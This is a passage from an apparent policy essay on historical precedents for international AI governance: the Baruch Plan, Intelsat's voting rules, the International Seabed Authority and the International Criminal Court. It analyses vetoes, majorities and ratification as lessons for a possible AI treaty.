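The safeguard was supposed to make any seizure of a plant a clear warning that the government responsible wanted war, because the seizure would have no innocent explanation. Other countries could then respond, alone or together, before that government could win by surprise. If five countries each had a fifth of the Authority's plants, a country that seized those on its territory would get a fifth of the world's capacity to make bombs, and the other four would have the rest on their territory.

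The Authority's charter would set principles for choosing the sites, but the consultants admitted that applying them would be hard. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* raises the questions of which mines should operate when the world does not need all their output, and how to keep stockpiles from becoming too large in one nation and too small in another. Whoever settled such questions would also decide which countries would have the advantage if the Authority collapsed. Geographic balance therefore makes control of the organisation less dangerous only if no single member controls the choice of sites.

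It would also have taken years to create. In 1946 the plants that had made material for the American bombs were all in the United States, and so were most of the people who knew how to run them. Until the Authority had built others elsewhere, a seizure by its strongest member would have left nobody with much to respond with. (The idea could carry over to AI data centres in several countries, although a host can copy model weights, which it cannot do with uranium.)

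### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the UN commission. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). By then he had altered the plan considerably. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the changes partly to vanity, since he did not want to be a messenger for other people's ideas, and partly to a wish to protect the United States if the plan failed.

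Baruch's best-known change concerned punishment. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto to protect them. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

The timetable mattered at least as much. In its letter introducing the consultants' plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee had already said it expected the United States to release its secrets in stages. The plan left the handover of American bombs to the end and set no date for the United States to stop making them. Baruch kept the stages and added a survey of Soviet resources as the first step.

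Baruch asked every country to surrender its formal veto, but his timetable left the United States with what Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would learn where the Soviet Union had its uranium and how far its scientists had got, and it could then abandon the process before giving up anything important. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

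Gromyko presented a Soviet plan five days after Baruch's speech. It reversed the order by putting American disarmament first.

| | Consultants' plan | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Punishment | Openness and warning, with a response by other states | Swift penalties without a veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |
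| American bombs | Surrendered at the end | Surrendered at the end | Destroyed within three months |

Gromyko's terms were no fairer than Baruch's. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs almost at once, while the Soviet Union would have punished its own violators under its own laws and could have vetoed any action by the Council. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow proposed the plan as propaganda and never expected Washington to accept it.

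### Why Moscow expected to lose the votes

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong thing. They argued that a veto over punishment would make little difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond with or without the Council's permission, and the only serious penalty was war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto strategically irrelevant.

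That argument is persuasive about punishing a great power, but it does not cover the Authority's ordinary work of choosing plant sites, licensing reactors and deciding which mines to open. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could be outvoted on any of these decisions, year after year, even if no country broke the rules. Gromyko wanted the veto to cover all atomic matters, which would have addressed this danger but also protected a country that cheated.

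Moscow had good reason to expect an American majority. The United States and its allies dominated the Security Council, and Soviet officials thought the General Assembly was even worse, so they insisted that the atomic commission report to the Council. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international body controlling atomic energy would probably be American in practice. The United States could direct such a body with an equal vote and no special privilege in the charter, as long as enough allies voted with it.

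The commission's own vote gave some support to this prediction. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, none voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The two abstentions were enough to defeat the plan, because an atomic authority without the Soviet Union was no use to anyone. But if the same twelve countries had been running an Authority by majority vote, the Soviet Union would have lost by ten to two. (Governments that backed the plan might have opposed Washington on particular sites or licences, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

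Soviet officials also feared inspections, because a survey of mines and laboratories would have identified targets for American bombers. The fear had some basis. Zaidi and Dafoe list American generals, including Curtis LeMay, who favoured a preventive strike in these years. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between the Baruch Plan and atomic attack.

### Whether any terms could have worked

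Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, opposed foreign inspectors and thought he could catch up. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. American leaders wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army, and by mid-1946 they were negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would get the blame.

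A deeper obstacle was that neither side could be safe during the transition. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and any timetable had to let one side see or keep something before the other. In December 1945 the State Department had tried a looser timetable, which allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. This might have made the steps less one-sided, but it could not have made the transition safe for both sides.

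Historians disagree about how seriously to take the American offer. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, whereas Gregg Herken attributes mixed motives to him. John Lewis Gaddis, by contrast, criticises Truman for committing to international control too early and so giving away bargaining power. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. If Maddock is right, Moscow never received a fair offer, so nobody can say whether it would have refused one.

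The evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe's view, but not overwhelmingly. They acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one, and that this is a single case, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. Their evidence is strongest on Stalin. If he valued his own bomb above anything the Authority could offer, neither a veto nor a better timetable would have changed his mind.

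Overconfidence also led Washington to demand more from a deal. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A leading AI power that overestimated its lead would likewise demand more than its prospects without a deal justified, and it might discover its mistake only when it was too late for an agreement.

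Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against applying the lessons of 1946 too directly to AI. One difference they list makes the second power's position harder. A state with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from having more, so the Soviet Union could become fairly safe without matching the American arsenal. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops being useful. A country that fell permanently behind in AI might therefore never become as safe, and would have even more to fear from a joint developer under its rival's control.

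### A privilege for one power and a threat to the other

The Soviet Union accepted an organisation with a veto in 1945 and refused one without it in 1946, but the veto was not the only difference between them. The Authority proposed in 1946 would also have taken over Soviet mines and ended the Soviet bomb programme, whereas UN membership required no comparable sacrifice. The Soviet Union might have refused to join the Authority even with a veto.

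Still, the Soviet objections show that when there is more than one strong state, terms that reassure one can frighten another. Letting the United States keep its bombs until the end made the plan safer for that country, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, attacked the plan for that reason. An AI treaty would repeat the mistake if it let the United States keep its most advanced systems until the last stage while China opened its data centres in the first. Equal votes would not necessarily help, since China might expect most members to side with Washington.

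One option is to give both rivals a veto, as in the Security Council. This would be tolerable for decisions about new training runs, but if the veto covered penalties, the two states best able to break the ban could block their own punishment.

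## Intelsat: an American majority that shrank by agreement

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first satellite system to carry telephone calls and television around the whole world. The United States held 61% of the votes and an American company managed the work. The other founding members, mostly American allies, accepted these terms, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union had refused to join an organisation in which it expected the United States to win every vote. Intelsat's members promised at the start to renegotiate the terms within a few years, and under the new terms of 1973 the United States lost its majority.

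### An American plan with foreign partners

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by researchers interested in a similar body for AI, traces the plan for Intelsat to April 1961. Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was behind in rockets but ahead in communications satellites, and Kennedy hoped a global satellite system would win friends in poor countries.

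Without his intervention, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own system. AT&T was working on satellites that moved across the sky, so it would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations. It also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, because most international calls went between the United States and Europe. The government preferred satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, which stay over the same spot and work with simpler stations.

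In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. It was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Joseph Pelton, who worked for COMSAT and Intelsat, recalls in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025) that the US government first expected COMSAT to make a separate deal with each country. The Europeans formed a coalition and insisted on an international organisation.

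When the United States and the Europeans met in Rome in February 1964, the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. COMSAT was still holding out for separate talks in March. The European reply, included in the State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, said that the governments were "determined to negotiate in common".

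### The majority and its floor

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), each member had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The members expected to spend $200 million, of which the United States would pay $122 million and Britain, the next largest member, $16.8 million.

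The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

Countries that joined later could together hold no more than 17% of the votes. Every founder's quota would shrink in the same proportion to make room for them, so each founder would keep at least 83% of its original share. The United States started with 61%, so its share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%, but the agreement's annex lists an initial share of 61.0%. A state that started with 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%.

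The difference matters because ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States controlled them when it had more than half the votes. However, it could not hold a meeting alone. The governing committee could meet only if the members present held at least 8.5 votes in addition to the American ones.

### Who could supply the extra votes

Fourteen kinds of decision required more than a majority, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, charges for using the system and COMSAT's fee for managing it. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. At the start the United States held 61 points, so passing such a decision took 73.5 and the United States needed support from other members. It could also block any of these decisions, because the others had only 39 points between them.

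If the committee failed to decide within sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, but only for decisions on the satellites, budgets, contracts and launches needed for the first stages of the system.

| Allies voting with the United States | Combined votes | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
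| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and West Germany | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

Even Britain fell a tenth of a point short of the lower margin, so no single ally could give the United States the votes it needed. Canada, Australia and Japan together reached it exactly, probably by design. With their support, the United States would still be 4 points short of the higher margin if every European member voted no. But after sixty days the lower margin was enough to approve building the first global system, so Europe could only delay it.

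On other important matters, such as COMSAT's fee, a united Europe could keep blocking a decision after the sixty days. But Britain, France or West Germany alone could end the block by siding with the United States and its three non-European partners.

New members would also weaken Europe's position. The founders' quotas shrank as countries joined, while the margins of 12.5 and 8.5 points stayed the same. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, they could combine with Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the full 12.5 points without any European vote. At the 17% ceiling, newcomers could supply those points alone. Most would have very little influence individually, because a seat on the committee required 1.5% of the votes, held either by one country or jointly by several.

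### COMSAT as voter and manager

The votes understate American influence, because COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system. Under policies set by the committee, it supervised the companies that designed and built the satellites, and it ran the satellites once they were in orbit. It chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. John Johnson, a vice-president of COMSAT, also chaired the committee, according to Pelton, who had worked under him.

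Other members could nominate technicians to help assess the designs, but the committee could select from the nominees only with COMSAT's agreement. A foreign government that doubted COMSAT's advice as manager therefore needed COMSAT's consent before its own expert could take part.

The rules on contracts also suited American companies. COMSAT and the committee had to seek the best equipment at the best price, and they were to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas only if competing bids were comparable. Pelton writes that Intelsat bought satellites from American manufacturers, including Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace, from the late 1960s into the 1980s. American companies had the most experience, so these purchases do not show that COMSAT favoured them unfairly. But they went on getting this business after the United States had lost its majority.

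Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge, but only for Intelsat's own system. The rule therefore helped them supply parts for that system rather than build a rival one.

### Why Europe accepted

European governments considered threatening to build a competing system, but Forethought reports that they recognised they lacked the technology. An American position paper of February 1964, in the State Department collection, similarly estimated that Europe would need at least several years to launch a communications satellite on its own rocket, and many years to launch a competitive system.

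The Europeans still had something to offer. The system needed ground stations on both sides of the Atlantic, and according to the position paper, European participation was desirable if the system was to cover its costs. The United States also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, through an international body in which each country had one vote.

The same paper advised the delegation to make the most of American bargaining power, which "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the final organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the first one.

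They got these assurances in the agreement, which was explicitly interim and required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and all parties promised to aim for new terms by January 1970. The new terms had to give every party a chance to help determine general policy.

But the interim agreement would stay in force until a new one replaced it, so a deadlock would have left the United States with its majority and COMSAT with its job. American negotiators hoped to prolong the interim period as long as possible. Europe was relying less on the promise itself than on having more bargaining power when the new agreement was negotiated.

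### What changed in 1973

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for Comsat History that the organisation had until then been "very much a creature of the United States", and that the talks centred on whether and how to make it international. Japan and Australia, which the United States had originally brought in to balance Europe, proposed the compromise that the final text drew on.

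The new agreement came into force in February 1973, three years later than planned. It limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. For the first time, the other members could outvote it on an ordinary decision. Their 60% would even have met the old requirement for important decisions, because it exceeded the American share by more than 12.5 percentage points.

COMSAT, an American company, also had to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff, but it had until 1979 to do so and kept running the satellites for six years after the United States lost its majority.

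The third change was a procedure for approving rival systems, although the new agreement still referred to a single global system. The United States had wanted to keep Intelsat as the only system, while France had wanted it to coordinate separate regional ones.

The United States could restrain rivals without using its votes, because the Europeans depended on American rockets. From 1965 an American directive prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. France and West Germany launched their Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and Europe's own Ariane rocket first flew in 1979. The United States had given up its voting majority years before it lost this more basic control over launches.

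COMSAT's share of the votes kept falling because the new rules tied votes to use. By the mid-1980s it was down to 23%, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. Intelsat's members had to agree on the formula only once, and votes then changed with traffic, whereas any change in IMF quotas needs American consent.

### A monopoly that lasted about a decade

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. This was quick for a new international organisation, although the agreement had set a target of late 1967 for global coverage. By the end of the decade more than 60 countries had joined and 28 of them operated ground stations, according to a University of Otago profile of the historian Hugh Slotten.

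The Cato Institute reports that capacity over the Atlantic rose by an average of 35% a year between 1965 and 1982, and that Intelsat cut its charges a dozen times in twenty years. American control therefore did not prevent the organisation from expanding its service and lowering its charges. But better technology would have lowered costs under any owner, so this does not prove that a monopoly was the best arrangement.

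Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, even though the Soviet Union stayed out. Soviet officials met the Americans in Geneva in June 1964 and objected to a majority based on telephone traffic. The Americans were not eager to win them over. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, had suggested holding the talks in June because by then negotiations with Europe would be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal".

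The Soviet Union later set up its own system, Intersputnik, which remained small. Most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic, so the country had little need for a global network. Intelsat could prosper alongside a small competitor, but a ban on dangerous AI might fail if there were one.

Domestic satellites, and then regional systems, weakened Intelsat's monopoly from the 1970s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed private American companies to compete with Intelsat, and in 1988 the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic. Gleason, an American official, testified to Congress in 1997 about Intelsat and its maritime counterpart, Inmarsat. He said that private companies could now provide the services Intelsat traditionally offered, and that its structure had "become difficult to sustain". Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

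Forethought argues that Intelsat was privatised mainly because it lost the support of rich countries. Competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices on busy routes, and its rules against price discrimination then required it to lower them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to court those countries. Washington may have cared less about the monopoly after losing control of it, but we can't infer this from the dates alone, since eleven years passed between the new agreement and Reagan's decision.

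### Capture or a fair price

Historians are more critical of the United States than Forethought is. In *Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race* (2022), Slotten concludes that the country used its economic power and technical dominance for political gain, though he accepts that it wanted to win over people in poorer countries. Siddiqi's (2025) review of the book finds even this too generous. He suggests that the United States may have offered former colonies small benefits in return for legal rules that would secure American dominance for decades.

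Poor countries had good reason to complain about how the United States and its partners made the agreement. Washington kept them out of the negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Those that joined later together got at most 17% of the votes. In 1976 several countries on or near the equator claimed the orbit above their territory, which Siddiqi cites as evidence that many resisted the American system.

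Forethought points out that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This is weak evidence of harmony, because members who know they will lose a vote have little reason to demand one. Better evidence comes from a case where the United States wanted something its partners strongly opposed.

In early 1964 the US Defense Department was planning to use COMSAT's future satellites for military communications, and one version of the plan would have reserved half the system for the department. The European governments called the idea a "political non-starter". According to the State Department documents, Sweden and Austria said flatly that they could not take part in such a system. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, General James O'Connell, warned that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical.

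Armed forces eventually built separate satellite systems. European objections were probably not the only reason, since the American documents also show opposition inside Washington. But the Europeans objected before they had any votes in Intelsat, and their objections carried weight because the system needed their participation.

If capture means using an organisation against its mandate, Intelsat was mostly not captured. Its mandate was to build one global system open to all countries, which also served American interests. For example, the United States pushed for satellites in high orbit partly because its military preferred them, but those satellites also made it cheaper for poor countries to connect. The American majority looks more like a condition for getting the system early. That condition was reasonable for Europe because the majority lasted less than nine years. It is harder to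 call it fair to countries that had no say in the terms, even if they gained from the service.

### A lead that everyone expected to fade

The agreement was possible because all sides expected the American technical lead to shrink. Forethought explains that the United States therefore cared more about influence in the early years than about control later. The first choices, especially the type of satellite, would shape the whole system, and the United States wanted to make them while nobody else could launch satellites.

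Europe could make concessions at the start for the same reason. It had no rival system in 1964, but it expected to have better technology by the time the talks reopened, so it would not have to depend on American goodwill. This resembles Ikenberry's bargain, in which a leader accepts limits while it is still ahead.

If both sides had expected the American lead to grow, the same promise would have been worth much less. The United States would have had more to lose by giving up its majority, Europe would have had less power to insist on it, and the interim rules would have stayed in force until the two sides agreed. Members of an AI monopoly would likewise have little reason to believe such a promise from a leading power that expected its advantage to grow.

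## The seabed authority and the criminal court: two bodies the United States stayed outside

Intelsat's founders gave the United States a majority of the votes and got a working satellite system. The countries behind the International Seabed Authority and the International Criminal Court also had to decide how much to concede to the United States, which was less willing to join. The Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its members rewrote its rules in 1994 to satisfy Washington, but the United States still has not joined. The court tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its founders rejected the main American demand in 1998, and it has operated without the United States since 2002.

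### A mining company for everyone

Potato-sized lumps of rock on parts of the deep Pacific floor contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which most of the world's countries adopted in 1982, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of mankind, and anyone who wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Multinational Monitor (1982) reported that the Authority would also have its own company, the Enterprise, to mine alongside private and state ventures.

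The Enterprise started with no ships, money or expertise, so the Convention required others to supply them. A company that wanted a mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and mining companies had to sell it their technology at a fair price if it could not buy anything as good on the open market. The Enterprise resembled the joint developer in today's AI plans, except that it would have had licensed competitors.

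President Reagan refused to sign the Convention. In a statement of 9 July 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted most of it, including its rules on navigation, but rejected the part on seabed mining. He complained that the United States would lack a fair role in decisions, that amendments could bind it without its approval, that companies would have to hand over technology, and that qualified miners could not be sure of getting a site. He did not complain about money, although the United States would have paid the largest share of the Enterprise's first mine.

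The conference had adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Reagan pointed out that the 21 countries that voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output. The mining system the majority had designed needed money and technology from countries that had not voted for it.

### The rewrite of 1994

By July 1994, 61 countries had ratified the Convention, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The Convention was due to come into force that November, and few of the Authority's first members would have been able to fund the Authority or mine the seabed. The UN secretary-general had been holding talks since 1990 about objections to the mining rules. The United Nations says these objections came mainly from the industrialised countries. The talks produced a second treaty,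 which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict. Most of Reagan's complaints have a matching section in this treaty (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994).

A Council of 36 states makes most of the Authority's important decisions. The 1982 text reserved one seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, a position that another country might take over. The 1994 Agreement instead reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention came into force. Only the United States can hold that seat, even if China's economy becomes larger.

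The Agreement also divides the Council into voting groups called chambers. Four large consumers or importers of the metals form one chamber, four of the biggest investors in seabed mining form another, and four major exporters form a third. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth. The table shows what the United States could do from its reserved seat among the consumers, assuming every member votes.

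| Decision | What it requires | American power |
|---|---|---|
| Most matters of substance | Two thirds of the Council, with no chamber opposed by majority | Can block with two allies in its chamber |
| Rejecting a mine that the Authority's expert commission has recommended | Two thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber | Can save the mine with one ally in its chamber |
| Budgets and other spending | A recommendation by consensus from a finance committee, on which the five largest contributors have seats | Can block alone |
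| Amending the rules on seabed mining | Consensus in the Council | Can block alone |

The finance committee must include the five largest contributors only until the Authority can cover its expenses from other income, while the other privileges have no time limit.

None of these rules gives the United States the power to direct the Authority. The rule on new mines comes close, because two members in the same four-seat chamber can push through a mine the expert commission has recommended, even if the other 34 members vote to reject it. This rule addressed Reagan's complaint about access to sites, but it left the Authority with little power to refuse a miner.

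The developing countries made their biggest concessions on the Enterprise. Members no longer had to finance its first mine. It had to begin with joint ventures, follow the same rules as other contractors and look for technology on the open market. Until it could operate independently, the Authority's ordinary staff would do its work, mostly studying metal prices and new technology. More than thirty years later, the Enterprise has not mined anything.

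### An offer the Senate never took up

The United States voted for the Agreement in the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 121 votes to 0 with 7 abstentions. The United States signed it the next day, and President Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate in October 1994 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Meanwhile, the United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member (UNCLOS Debate, *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns*). The Agreement allowed provisional membership only until November 1998. The full Senate has never voted on the treaties, so the United States lost its place.

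The other countries had satisfied the Clinton administration in negotiations, and a Senate committee found in *Senate Executive Report 108-10* that the Agreement had met the objections of the United States and other industrialised countries. But a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 of the 100 can always stop one, and no foreign government could bargain with every senator who might vote no.

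Some opponents had always objected to more than the mining rules. In *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the Convention, quotes Reagan's diary. On 29 June 1982 Reagan wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". Ten days later he told the public that those provisions were the problem. One diary line doesn't prove that he would have refused a better offer, and later presidents did want to join. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a state will join once its published demands are met.

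The United States also had less reason to join because its ships already enjoyed most of the Convention's benefits. It had announced in 1983 that it would follow the Convention's rules on navigation as customary law. A joint AI developer that gave its medical discoveries to every country would also weaken the incentive to join, though to a lesser degree, since a state could get the discoveries without being a member.

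The concessions of 1994 helped bring in other industrialised countries, and by 2004 the Convention had 145 parties. The other members lose little from the reserved seat while the United States stays away, because another country can sit there. But the changes to the Enterprise applied at once, and the developing countries did not get its funding back when the United States failed to ratify.

### American licences for the international seabed

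For decades the Authority's monopoly did the United States almost no harm, because nobody could mine the deep sea at a profit. Reagan had acknowledged in 1982 that demand did not yet justify such mining. On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (White House, 2025), in which he claimed a "core national security and economic interest" in leading the field. He wanted supplies of metal that no foreign adversary controlled.

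The order directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American ocean and weather agency, to speed up its reviews of mining in international waters. NOAA acts under a 1980 law that Congress passed as a stopgap during the treaty negotiations, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Parts of that area overlap sites that the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga are exploring under contract with the Authority.

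NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November. Certification would not allow mining to begin. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that NOAA would next prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments. NOAA had already certified an exploration application from the company, and two conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). (In November the government also auctioned leases off American Samoa, but that seabed is in American waters, where the Authority has no powers.)

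Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that in the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, companies had sought or obtained American rights to an area about half as large as the one already designated for mining internationally. The Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, and its Council delayed them again in July 2026, as Eco-Business reports in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. No company has yet asked the Authority for permission to mine the seabed commercially, and nobody has begun doing so anywhere.

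NOAA holds that deep-sea mining is a freedom of the high seas, so a country outside the Convention needs no permission from the Authority. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage before it lets anyone mine. Even if he is right, those duties would only limit how American companies mine and would not restore the Authority's monopoly.

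Membership might have made a difference, because the United States, with its reserved seat, could have sent the same companies to the Authority, where the 1994 rules favour applicants. But it might also have left the Convention once the rules became inconvenient, so the seabed case cannot show how long a privilege would keep a member in.

### A court without an American veto

When governments met in Rome in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted the UN Security Council to control which cases reached the court, but the conference refused. Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, a member state can refer a case, and the prosecutor can open one with the judges' approval. The Security Council can also refer cases and can suspend an investigation for twelve months at a time.

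This compromise reversed the effect of the veto. The American proposal would have let any permanent member stop a case by voting no. Under the Statute, the Council must pass a resolution to suspend a case, so any one of them can veto the suspension. To protect an American general, the United States would need nine votes on the Council and no veto from Russia, China, Britain or France.

The conference adopted the Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel voted against it. President Clinton nevertheless signed it on 31 December 2000, and President George W. Bush later renounced the signature, as ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports. The seabed agreement, unlike the Statute, met US demands, but the United States signed both treaties without ratifying either.

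Staying out of the criminal court gave Americans only partial protection. Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* explains that the court can try members' nationals for crimes anywhere, and anyone for crimes on a member's territory. An American soldier could therefore face trial over a crime in Afghanistan, which joined the court. Washington wants the court to have power only over members' nationals, which would exempt citizens of non-member countries.

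The court now has 125 members. It has opened investigations in 17 situations besides Palestine, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). It has issued warrants for more than 70 people, according to Khaama Press' *US Imposes Sanctions on ICC Following Former Judge's Nobel Peace Prize Win*. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, was due to open on 30 November 2026. The United States has sometimes helped, for instance by sharing evidence of Russian war crimes in 2023. But the court has no police and relies on governments to arrest suspects. President Putin of Russia and Prime Minister Netanyahu of Israel, whose countries are not members, remain free despite its warrants.

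The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor in February 2025, and later on judges and other staff. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). On 9 October it announced sanctions on the whole court. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a statement quoted in JNS's *US sanctions entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*. The Treasury allowed most dealings with the court to continue for 180 days, so the sanctions should take full effect on 7 April 2027.

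American pressure is already disrupting the court's work. ABC News reports that payments to victims have been delayed and a medical project has slipped by more than a year. Seven countries have announced in the past year that they are leaving, and Chad cited the United States as a reason. Some remaining members want to offer concessions, such as immunity for sitting heads of state or for soldiers on international missions. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) warns that meeting the American demands would let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute. In return, the members would get only relief from sanctions, since Washington is not offering to join.

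The court has operated for 24 years without giving the United States a veto over its cases, though nobody knows how well it will survive full sanctions. The lack of a veto also helps to explain the present conflict, because the United States could have used one in the Security Council to stop the warrant for Netanyahu. The United States would then have been less of a threat to the court, but the court would have been much less independent.

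### How much each body needs its strongest state

The criminal court can work without the United States because each trial is useful by itself. Duterte's trial, for example, can go ahead whether or not the United States accepts the court's authority. The seabed authority is more vulnerable because an American mine would break its monopoly, but it could still regulate its members' mines elsewhere. A ban on advanced AI, however, would fail if either the United States or China stayed out.

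An AI monopoly would also be tested much sooner than the seabed authority was. The Authority for decades forbade something nobody could do at a profit. Companies already make money from advanced AI, so the strongest states would have to give up something valuable from the start.

A joint AI laboratory might find it hard to operate against American wishes, even if it could do useful research without the United States. American sanctions threaten the criminal court's access to banks, software and dollars. The laboratory would need all of these, and American chips as well.

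China might be no easier to bind. Human Rights Watch reports that late in 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration that the court and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, apparently agree on resisting outside judges, which is a bad sign for any AI treaty that relies on penalties.

The seabed case suggests that members should tie major concessions to ratification. They could agree, for example, that a leading power's veto and any limits on the joint developer would take effect only after that power's legislature had approved the treaty. They could also keep the whole treaty out of force until named states had ratified it, so that nobody closed a programme for a ban that others could ignore. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them,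 including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so it has never come into force.

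## CERN and Urenco: joint technology without a controlling member

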